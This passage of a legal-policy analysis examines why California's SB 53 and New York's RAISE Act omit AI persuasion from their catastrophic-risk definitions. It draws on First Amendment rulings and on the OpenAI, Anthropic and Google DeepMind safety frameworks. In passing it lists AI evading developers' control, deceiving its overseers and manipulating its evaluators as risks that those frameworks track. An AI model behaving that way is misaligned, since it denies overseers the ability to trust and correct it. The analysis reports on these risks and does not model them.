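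Even so, the item on crime was broader than California's. It covered any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, along with "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime." Solicitation means urging someone else to commit a crime, so it usually involves persuasion. If a model, with nobody directing it, had talked people into attacks that killed 100 others, its conduct would easily have fit this wording. SB 53's shorter list of crimes leaves out solicitation, so California would have to argue that the model had in effect committed the murders itself.

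New York also counted damage to "rights in money or property". That might have covered investors' losses from a false rumor if spreading the rumor was a crime under the penal law. California's definition does not cover those losses.

Neither the March text nor the June text mentions persuasion, manipulation or elections. Both cover influence over people only when it is criminal and has enormous consequences.

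Besides requiring reports, the June bill barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the drafters had added political manipulation to the definition of critical harm, New York would have been banning the release of models for being too persuasive, and a court would probably have treated that as a restriction on speech rather than a disclosure rule. The First Amendment was therefore a better reason to leave persuasion out of this bill than out of SB 53.

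### What the sponsors said about scope

The sponsors gave other reasons for the bill's scope. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared safety plans for AI to seatbelts and airbags. The press release describes the bill as protection against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction", focused on "the most urgent, severe risks". Its examples include scams run from Cambodia, the surveillance of citizens in China, and OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

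To describe the wider danger, Gounardes quoted a passage from the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio that listed large-scale effects on jobs, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and loss of control. Five days later, California's working group published nearly the same list, which Scott Wiener quoted in support of SB 53. Both sponsors quoted passages that left out manipulation, although both reports listed it elsewhere.

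Bores's main statement of purpose was about what companies should do, not which dangers they should look for. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a memo that Bores released with the original bill asked AI labs to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. A company could meet all four demands for persuasion as easily as for bioweapons.

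Even New York's first definition had a precedent in an earlier California bill, the vetoed SB 1047, which used the term "critical harm" for a similar list. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that parts of the RAISE Act mirrored that bill.

The bill's wide support may have given the sponsors another reason to keep it narrow. *RTFB the RAISE Act* reports that Senate Democrats voted 37 to 1 in favor and Senate Republicans 21 to 0. Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 for the bill, while Assembly Republicans split 24 to 22. Adding a duty on political persuasion could easily have lost Republican votes, since many in the party regard government action against misinformation as censorship. But the bill would have passed without those votes, so keeping them was at most a modest reason to leave persuasion out.

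### The deal with the governor

The legislature did not send the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul until December 9, 2025. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its entire text with California's law. Hochul and Bores settled on a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 and the amendment on March 27, 2026.

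The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the entire original article. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Cooley, describes the new framework requirements, including the term "catastrophic risk", as copied from California.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
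|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| Number of events | No limit stated | One incident |
| Weapons | Creating or using one | Expert-level help with one |
| Conduct by the model | Most serious penal-law crimes, including soliciting or aiding them | The shorter list of crimes in SB 53, and cyberattacks |
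| Evading control | Something developers had to test for | A listed danger |
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The amendment dropped the wording on solicitation, so the act clearly covers less criminal persuasion. It also dropped the ban on releasing risky models, which would have been the hardest part of a persuasion rule to defend in court. By March 2026 New York could have added persuasion with much less constitutional risk than in June 2025, but by then the two sides were negotiating over how much of California's text to accept.

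For that reason, New York's final definition is very weak evidence of what New Yorkers thought about persuasion. Cooley and MultiState both describe a negotiation over which companies the law would cover, what they would have to file and how large the fines would be. Neither mentions a dispute over persuasion or free speech. The June 2025 definition is better evidence, because New York's legislators chose its broad item on crime and did not list loss of control as a separate danger. It still deserves less weight than an independently written list, because it draws heavily on SB 1047.

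New York did keep one power that California lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the law and can write rules, and the law allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office cannot rewrite the definition of catastrophic risk, but it might be able to ask developers for the results of persuasion tests if a court agreed that these concern "safety and transparency" under the law. A developer could then sue over compelled speech, and New York has been fighting such lawsuits since 2022.

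### New York's hateful conduct law

In May 2022 a white gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo and streamed the attack online. New York responded with the Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social media networks to let users report hateful conduct and to publish a policy on how they handle the reports, but does not require them to remove any posts. The law defines hateful conduct as using a network to "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" a group because of race, religion, sex or another listed trait.

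Eugene Volokh, the law professor who co-wrote *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, sued along with the video sites Rumble and Locals to block a New York disclosure law about harmful speech. In February 2023 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. The injunction had been in place for two years when Bores and Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act.

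The state appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In August 2025, in *Volokh v. James*, two of the three judges concluded that the outcome depended on what the law required. If a network only had to publish its moderation policy, whatever it was, the lenient *Zauderer* test applied and the law would pass. The judges reasoned that moderation policies might be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not." They compared such a rule to one that makes chain restaurants post calorie counts.

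On the second reading, networks had to write their policies around the state's definition of hateful conduct, which included protected speech such as satire and campaigning. *Zauderer* would then not apply, and the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, the kind of test used in *Central Hudson*. New York could inform users with a neutral rule instead, and the judges called the link between publishing policies and preventing another massacre "tenuous at best". They thought this reading was more natural, but asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, to decide what the law meant.

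In June 2026 the Court of Appeals voted four to three for the reading that saves the law. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026) explains that a social media network can now comply by having a button for complaints of any kind and a policy of never removing anything. The dissenters objected that this reading takes hateful conduct out of the Hateful Conduct Law. The case went back to the Second Circuit, which Mann and Polster expect to lift the injunction.

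The Second Circuit's distinction is a problem for anyone who wants to add persuasion to the RAISE Act. The Act requires large developers to explain how they handle dangers that the state has defined. If "manipulation" were one of those dangers, companies would have to organize part of their frameworks around the state's idea of improper influence, much as networks would have had to organize their policies around its idea of hate. A rule that companies must publish whatever policy they have on persuasion would resemble the kind the distinction allows, but a company could satisfy it by saying it had none.

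New York could reply that companies already do this for weapons and theft, but the state may outlaw those, whereas most political persuasion is protected speech. A definition limited to fraud would avoid the problem, but the law already covers fraud when a model commits it without human oversight.

### The pricing and disinformation cases

New York has done better in two other cases. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act makes retailers tell customers when they use personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation sued, and Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. Extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, show that Rakoff applied *Zauderer*. He reasoned that the notice is "necessarily accurate" because a shop has to post it only when it has used personal data to set the price. The federation had cited Ninth Circuit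 cases holding that a literally true notice can still mislead, but Rakoff found no plausible claim that this one did.

The federation's appeal was before the Second Circuit in early 2026. *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (National Retail Federation, 2026) argues that *Zauderer* was the wrong test and that Rakoff chose a test too early in the case. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the state that February.

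Even if New York wins the case over its pricing notice, a duty to report how persuasive a model is would be harder to defend. A shop knows whether it used a customer's data, but a developer would have to choose an audience, an issue and a comparison to measure persuasiveness, and the answer would change with each choice.

The Stop Hiding Hate Act comes closest to persuasion. It requires large social media companies to report to the state on how they define and moderate content including disinformation, extremism and foreign political interference. Elon Musk's X Corp. sued in June 2025, the same month the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) reports that Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit in August 2026, ruling that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle". Cronan reasoned that the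 law only requires companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings", which is close to the reasoning behind *Zauderer*.

Cronan's ruling is the best sign so far that New York could require AI companies to report on manipulation. But it is a trial judge's decision, and it is hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's warning about disclosures based on the state's own categories. X had already won limits on a similar California law in the Ninth Circuit.

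The 2026 rulings came too late to influence the RAISE Act, because Hochul signed the amendment in March of that year. In 2025 a cautious lawyer could reasonably have advised against a persuasion category. The hateful conduct injunction was in force, the Second Circuit had just warned against state definitions of bad speech, and the state's only clear win was over price notices.

The legislature's record, though, suggests that such advice would not have stopped it. After the 2023 injunction, New York enacted the Stop Hiding Hate Act and the pricing law, and businesses sued over each. A legislature afraid of compelled speech cases would be unlikely to order social media companies to report on disinformation. Bores and Gounardes may have been more careful than their colleagues, particularly with a bill the governor might veto, but this record makes fear of a lawsuit a less convincing explanation.

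### Where New York put deepfakes and chatbots

Other New York laws cover some forms of deceptive or manipulative AI. Since 2024, the state's election law has required a disclosure on political messages that contain deceptive AI-made images, audio or video. In May 2025, a month before the RAISE Act passed, Hochul signed a budget bill with rules for companion chatbots, programs that act as a user's friend or partner. MultiState reports that these chatbots must have a protocol for users who talk about harming themselves and must give users a notice. Another 2025 law requires advertisements to disclose the use of synthetic performers.

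These laws suggest that New York's legislature regulates AI separately in each setting. Elections, companionship, advertising and shopping each have their own rules, usually a required disclosure, while the RAISE Act covers mass casualties and enormous losses. A legislator who took this approach could have left persuasion out of the RAISE Act without considering the First Amendment. Free speech law may still have influenced the choice to require notices rather than ban content.

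The separate laws, however, deal mainly with fakery and with users in distress, and even together they do not amount to a rule on persuasion. A general-purpose chatbot that openly identified itself as AI, used no fake media and persuaded a million people to change their votes could comply with all of them.

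## Company safety policies as another explanation

Several AI companies published frameworks for catastrophic risk before any state required them, and most of those frameworks had no category for persuasion. If California and New York mainly made this practice mandatory, their laws may omit persuasion because the companies' frameworks did, regardless of what the First Amendment allows.

### What the states took from the companies

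SB 53 drew on what AI companies were already doing, as California's legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces. The legislature found that the major developers had already made "the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" an industry best practice, but that some of them reported too little. The law also requires each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so companies' choices will keep influencing what the law requires of them.

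Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the same account when it supported the bill. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. It wanted a law because competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic (2025) had made the same argument in a public endorsement on September 8, three days before the committee's hearing.

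Company safety policies were about two years old when SB 53 became law. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write frameworks for severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, counts twelve developers that have published one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

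Companies also defined catastrophe by deaths and financial damage before the states did. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". SB 53 uses the same kind of measure with far lower thresholds.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

One leading company, OpenAI, did treat persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) tracked persuasion alongside three other categories, which were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model could produce equally strong persuasion at almost no cost.

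OpenAI defined four levels of persuasion risk.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Negligible effect |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an average person | An effect like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
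| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nations, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards were applied, and would stop developing one that still scored "critical". It had therefore promised to keep a model off the market for being too persuasive, which a state could hardly order without facing strict scrutiny.

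But the levels were hard to apply. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and did not explain how to test whether a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent. Later experiments in which models beat champion debaters suggest that AI has passed the "medium" level, at least in conversation. They cannot show whether it has reached "high", because winning over paid participants one at a time is very different from changing a country.

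### Why OpenAI removed it

OpenAI dropped the category on April 15, 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
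- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can prevent or repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not specify which criteria they failed. Severity is one likely answer, since the company stressed its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, and measurability is another. It is less clear whether persuasion fails the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A propaganda campaign takes months to work, but a country may have no practical way to rerun an election that the campaign decided.

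The new framework also had a second tier, called Research Categories, for dangers that did not yet meet the criteria but that OpenAI thought worth studying. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there but left persuasion out of both tiers. The framework still covered deception of the people overseeing a model, in the second tier, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) that a model uses to carry out a larger attack. SB 53 similarly distinguishes deceiving a developer from misleading the public.

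OpenAI left the rest of the problem to other policies. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its support for bills in Florida and California on content provenance, meaning records of where media came from. So OpenAI wanted state law to address part of the problem, but through separate bills about synthetic media.

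These policies serve a different purpose from the policy OpenAI gave up. Monitoring may catch a customer who runs a propaganda campaign on OpenAI's service, but the company cannot use it to learn, before release, how much more persuasive a new model is than the last one.

OpenAI did not mention free speech when it explained the change, either in the framework or in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The First Amendment binds only governments, so OpenAI had no constitutional reason to mention it. OpenAI also kept its restrictions on political uses, which limit what customers can do with its models far more directly than a laboratory test does. If it had mainly been worried about suppressing speech, it would more likely have dropped those restrictions first.

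### What the critics replied

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a report for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher at Brookings and other institutions, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

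In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a Research Category. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, and noted that similar frameworks at other labs did not include it.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision anonymously to Fortune. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, because the risk is hard to test before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn illustrated the ambivalence with research that used persuasive chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measures only how far beliefs move would give such a chatbot the same score as one spreading the conspiracy theory.

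This defense is a convincing argument against automatically banning the release of highly persuasive models, but a less convincing one for removing persuasion from the framework. OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category while it worked out a better test, since the framework says those categories are for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

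Anthropic also cited a lack of knowledge. In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments", and said it was consulting experts. The policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for cyberattacks, because Anthropic did not yet know where that threshold should be. The company still promised to assess cyberattack capability regularly and document important results, and it could have promised the same for persuasion.

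The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no persuasion threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (roughly, AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) and automated research. The policy mentions manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do to the people who use or evaluate it. Anthropic handles the state's requirements in a separate compliance framework. The company's December 2025 announcement of that framework listed the risks it covers as cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and did not mention persuasion.

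By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company must review a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower warning levels in some risk areas, and nothing in the announcement suggested that it had withdrawn the critical level for manipulation.

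Unlike OpenAI's old scale, this definition requires severe harm as well as a large change in beliefs, so a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories would not meet it. But Google DeepMind still has to decide which contexts are high-stakes and how much harm counts as severe. A company can make and revise those judgments privately, while a state that wrote them into law would have to defend them in court.

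OpenAI has brought manipulation back in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53, covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. SB 53 does not require this. OpenAI probably included manipulation because the document also covers its commitments under the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies should assess.

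OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks in the document but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This suggests that if SB 53 had covered persuasion, a company could probably have complied by publishing a few paragraphs about why it had no threshold yet.

### Whether lawmakers copied the companies

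The dates rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which OpenAI dropped persuasion and the states followed.

| Date | Company policies | State bills |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI begins tracking persuasion | |
| June 2024 | | SB 1047 covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime |
| March 2025 | | The first RAISE Act text covers weapons and autonomous crime |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | |
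| July 2025 | | SB 53 lists four dangerous capabilities, none of them persuasion |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation on September 22 | Legislators make SB 53's last major amendments on September 5, and Newsom signs it on September 29 |
| March 2026 | | New York adopts California's definition |

When Scott Wiener's SB 1047 left persuasion out, OpenAI had been tracking it for months on a published scale that the bill's drafters could have borrowed. The first text of the RAISE Act also came out before OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

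OpenAI's decision could still have influenced the later drafts. Between April 15 and September 22, 2025, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a threshold for persuasion in its main framework, and legislators settled SB 53's definition in that period. Adding persuasion that summer would have meant asking companies to do something that the best-known developer had just stopped doing. The bill's supporters would also have lost one of their best arguments against industry opposition, that the bill merely formalized existing practice.

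By March 2026 New York could have pointed to Google DeepMind's definition, but by then it was adopting California's text.

The lists of risks suggest that legislators copied the idea of a framework more closely than its contents. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but SB 53 does not list this as a danger. It does list murder, assault, extortion and theft, for which neither company had a threshold. SB 53's finding about best practice concerns writing and publishing frameworks, and does not endorse any company's choice of risks.

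A shared view among experts probably explains more of the overlap than direct copying does. OpenAI's "net new" criterion closely resembles the advice on marginal risk that California's working group gave two months later. OpenAI's preference for immediate harm resembles SB 53's single-incident rule, though legislators added that rule to address business groups' complaints. People who approach the problem this way tend to choose dangers that involve an identifiable event and deaths that can be counted, and persuasion rarely involves either.

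That is a good reason for a legislature not to write its own persuasion threshold, but a weaker reason to leave persuasion out of a law that lets companies set the thresholds, especially now that Google DeepMind has written one. The omission also limits the law's control over policy changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, and Anthropic has praised the law for stopping companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. But that duty covers only protocols for catastrophic risk, so Google DeepMind could probably delete its manipulation threshold without having to publish a justification under SB 53.

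### Whether politics influenced the companies

Free speech could also have affected the laws indirectly, if political pressure had first led companies to drop persuasion from their safety policies. This is possible because OpenAI made its decision in the spring of 2025, when Republicans in Congress were writing to AI companies about censorship. A company that tested its models for political persuasion could have been accused of deciding which opinions people might hear, and one that gave in to such pressure would be unlikely to admit it.

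Little else supports the idea. None of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted suggested it, and Etzioni suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI's 2023 rules did give it one, because a "high" score for persuasion would have blocked a release. Even that motive is uncertain, since the 2025 framework lets OpenAI release models with "high" capabilities if it has adequate safeguards, so it could have kept the category without blocking its products.

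Google DeepMind added its manipulation level five months later, under the same administration, so any political pressure did not keep every company away from the subject. That pressure also could not explain why SB 1047 omitted persuasion in 2024, when OpenAI was still tracking it.

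## The rulings against California's election deepfake laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed two laws against fake audio and video in elections, AB 2839 and AB 2655. John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against AB 2839 under the First Amendment and against AB 2655 under Section 230. If any court decisions made SB 53's drafters wary of regulating persuasion, it was most likely these, because they concerned AI and California's own recent laws.

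### What the laws required

Governor Newsom signed both laws on September 17, 2024. AB 2839 applied to people who spread deceptive election media, and AB 2655 to the large platforms that host it. Both covered "materially deceptive content", which each defined, in nearly the same words, as digitally created or altered audio or visual media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Neither covered text, so a chatbot could have written arguments for a candidate without breaking either law.

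Mendez summarized AB 2839 in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The law barred anyone from knowingly and with malice distributing an election message that used faked media to show a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if the message was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result without good reason. It applied for 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, for 60 days afterward.

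Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and satirists could post parodies, but only with a label. The label on a parody video had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text in the video.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes the duties the law imposed. A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the law's conditions within 72 hours. It also had to find and remove copies. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could seek a court order against a platform that left something up, but the law gave nobody a way to sue over a wrongful removal. The law exempted satire and parody without defining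 them.

### The Harris video and the lawsuits

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On July 26, 2024, he posted one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which an imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like that "should be illegal".

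Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) cites a version of AB 2655 from February 14, 2024, five months before Kohls posted the video, although Mendez's first order gives the impression that the video led to the laws. The group, a conservative legal organization that opposes the law, contends only that legislators sped up the bill after Newsom's post.

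Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by his lawyers. Musk's X Corp., the video site Rumble and the satirical website the Babylon Bee sued later, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, a California attorney who had wanted to repost the Harris video. Mendez combined their cases. X Corp. and Rumble challenged AB 2655, while Kohls, the Bee and Rickert challenged both laws.

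### The first injunction

Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, fifteen days after it took effect. The state had argued that the law covered only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, which *United States v. Alvarez* seemed to let states punish. Mendez answered that the justices in *Alvarez* meant established harms, such as invasion of privacy or impersonating a government officer, not damage to "electoral integrity."

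He also rejected the state's comparison with defamation. AB 2839 did not require that anyone suffer actual harm, and its reference to "electoral prospects" covered much more than reputation. He thought the law might even apply to AI-generated estimates of voter turnout, if someone decided they undermined confidence in a result. He found that California had used "a hammer instead of a scalpel", though he accepted that it had a compelling interest in fair elections.

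Mendez also ruled against the labeling requirement. On Kohls's video, text of the required size would have filled the screen, which Mendez considered an undue burden under any of the tests the state proposed. He left in place one provision, which required audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes. At this stage, he also wrote that labeling requirements could be constitutional if legislators drafted them narrowly enough.

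A spokesperson for Newsom told Fortune (2024) that the governor's office was confident the courts would uphold the state's power to regulate deepfakes, but the state did not appeal the injunction. California kept its less ambitious rules. One, mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), requires candidates and political committees to disclose when they use AI to create or substantially alter an ad.

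### How Section 230 defeated AB 2655

The state held off enforcing AB 2655 in the first half of 2025 under a court order listed on the PacerMonitor docket. On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230, a federal statute, preempted (displaced) the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its written judgment, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), on August 20. The judgment bars the state from enforcing any part of AB 2655 against X Corp. or Rumble and expressly leaves their First Amendment claims undecided.

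Section 230 bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The dispute was over whether AB 2655 treated X and Rumble as publishers, since nobody contested that they were online services or that their users had provided the videos. Mendez found that all three of the law's main duties treated them as publishers. Taking content down is a publisher's decision, adding a label resembles editing, and the duty to handle reports existed only to support the other two. A separate clause of Section 230 protects services that give users tools for blocking objectionable material, but AB 2655 would have exposed a platform to a lawsuit if the state objected to its reporting tool.

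Mendez also thought platforms would remove too much in order to avoid lawsuits. They would have to know what each candidate had really said, and the 2026 elections alone would have at least 866 candidates. The law did not define "elected official", so it might have covered several hundred thousand more people nationwide. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand.

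The state has made three main arguments on appeal, which X Corp.'s brief quotes and disputes. The first is that AB 2655 does not regulate platforms' editorial choices because it leaves them no discretion over the content it covers. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking that discretion away from publishers, and that platforms would still have to decide which videos met the law's definition.

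The state also argues that platforms only have to respond to reports, not monitor what users post. The company answers that Section 230 covers removal as well as monitoring, and that the duty to find copies requires monitoring anyway. Finally, the state contends that a platform would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. That argument is too broad, because every state law creates a duty to obey it, so Section 230 would never displace one.

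Mendez first decided the platforms' Section 230 claims against AB 2655. California then settled the remaining constitutional claims in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), promising not to enforce the law against any interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The settlement meant that Mendez did not have to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, and no court has decided that question. Kohls's lawyers write that Mendez did not address AB 2655 because California had already agreed not to enforce it, but the court's documents show that the Section 230 decision came before that agreement.

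### Why AB 2839 violated the First Amendment

On August 29, 2025, Mendez issued his final decision on AB 2839, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He first found that the law was content-based because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and voting machines. It also discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate or reduce confidence in an election. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could be illegal, while a fake of the same candidate rescuing a child was not. The law also favored some speakers, since candidates and broadcasters could post deceptive material with a disclaimer.

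The state again compared the law to the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, and that only the person harmed can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required no victim and let any recipient sue, even over a repost, so almost anyone could "act as a censorship czar". The privacy group EPIC, which supported the state, suggested comparing AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

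The state also asked Mendez to uphold the law because it had many valid uses, such as against fraudulent deepfakes. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, courts must weigh a law's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones. Mendez held that this test could not justify upholding a law that discriminates by viewpoint, because such a law discriminates every time the state applies it.

Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny. Mendez found that California met the first of the test's two requirements because it had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, which told people not to vote, and an expert's evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep them from the polls.

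The evidence was weaker than that finding suggests. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's brief, California's own expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited, and an expert for the plaintiffs reported that their effects are small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. A state defending a law about persuasive chatbots could cite much better measurements, such as those of Hackenburg and colleagues, though these come mostly from paid participants.

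**Less restrictive means.** California lost on the second half because Mendez thought the state could protect elections while restricting less speech. Legislators could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, or to falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters. They could have let only harmed candidates sue. The state could also have relied on counter-speech, meaning replies that correct a falsehood, or paid for public education about AI.

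California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert said fact-checking already works at scale, citing the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, in which users of X attach corrections to posts. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because the state had to prove that the alternatives would fail and had not shown that it had explored any.

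Counter-speech works well against a viral video because critics can see it and rebut it. It would work less well against a chatbot that persuades people in private conversations, because critics never learn what it said. California did not need that argument for AB 2839, but a state could use it to defend a narrower law on covert persuasion by AI.

**The label on parody.** The state argued that Kohls and the Bee had nothing to fear, because a parody does not pretend to be authentic. But people had mistaken some of their videos for real, and the state itself had told the court in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris video. California then defended the label as an ordinary disclosure, like those that campaign finance law requires. Mendez answered that a parody is a creative work and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He wrote that forcing a parody's maker to add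 one is compelled speech, which must pass strict scrutiny.

The state offered to give up the type-size requirement. The law would then have required labels on parody but not on fakes meant to deceive, and Mendez saw no reason why California would have a special interest in labeling parody. He now rejected the audio provision as well, because it applied only to candidates' fakes of themselves. The order does not rule out a small label on all deceptive political media, but it offers less support for labels than the first order did.

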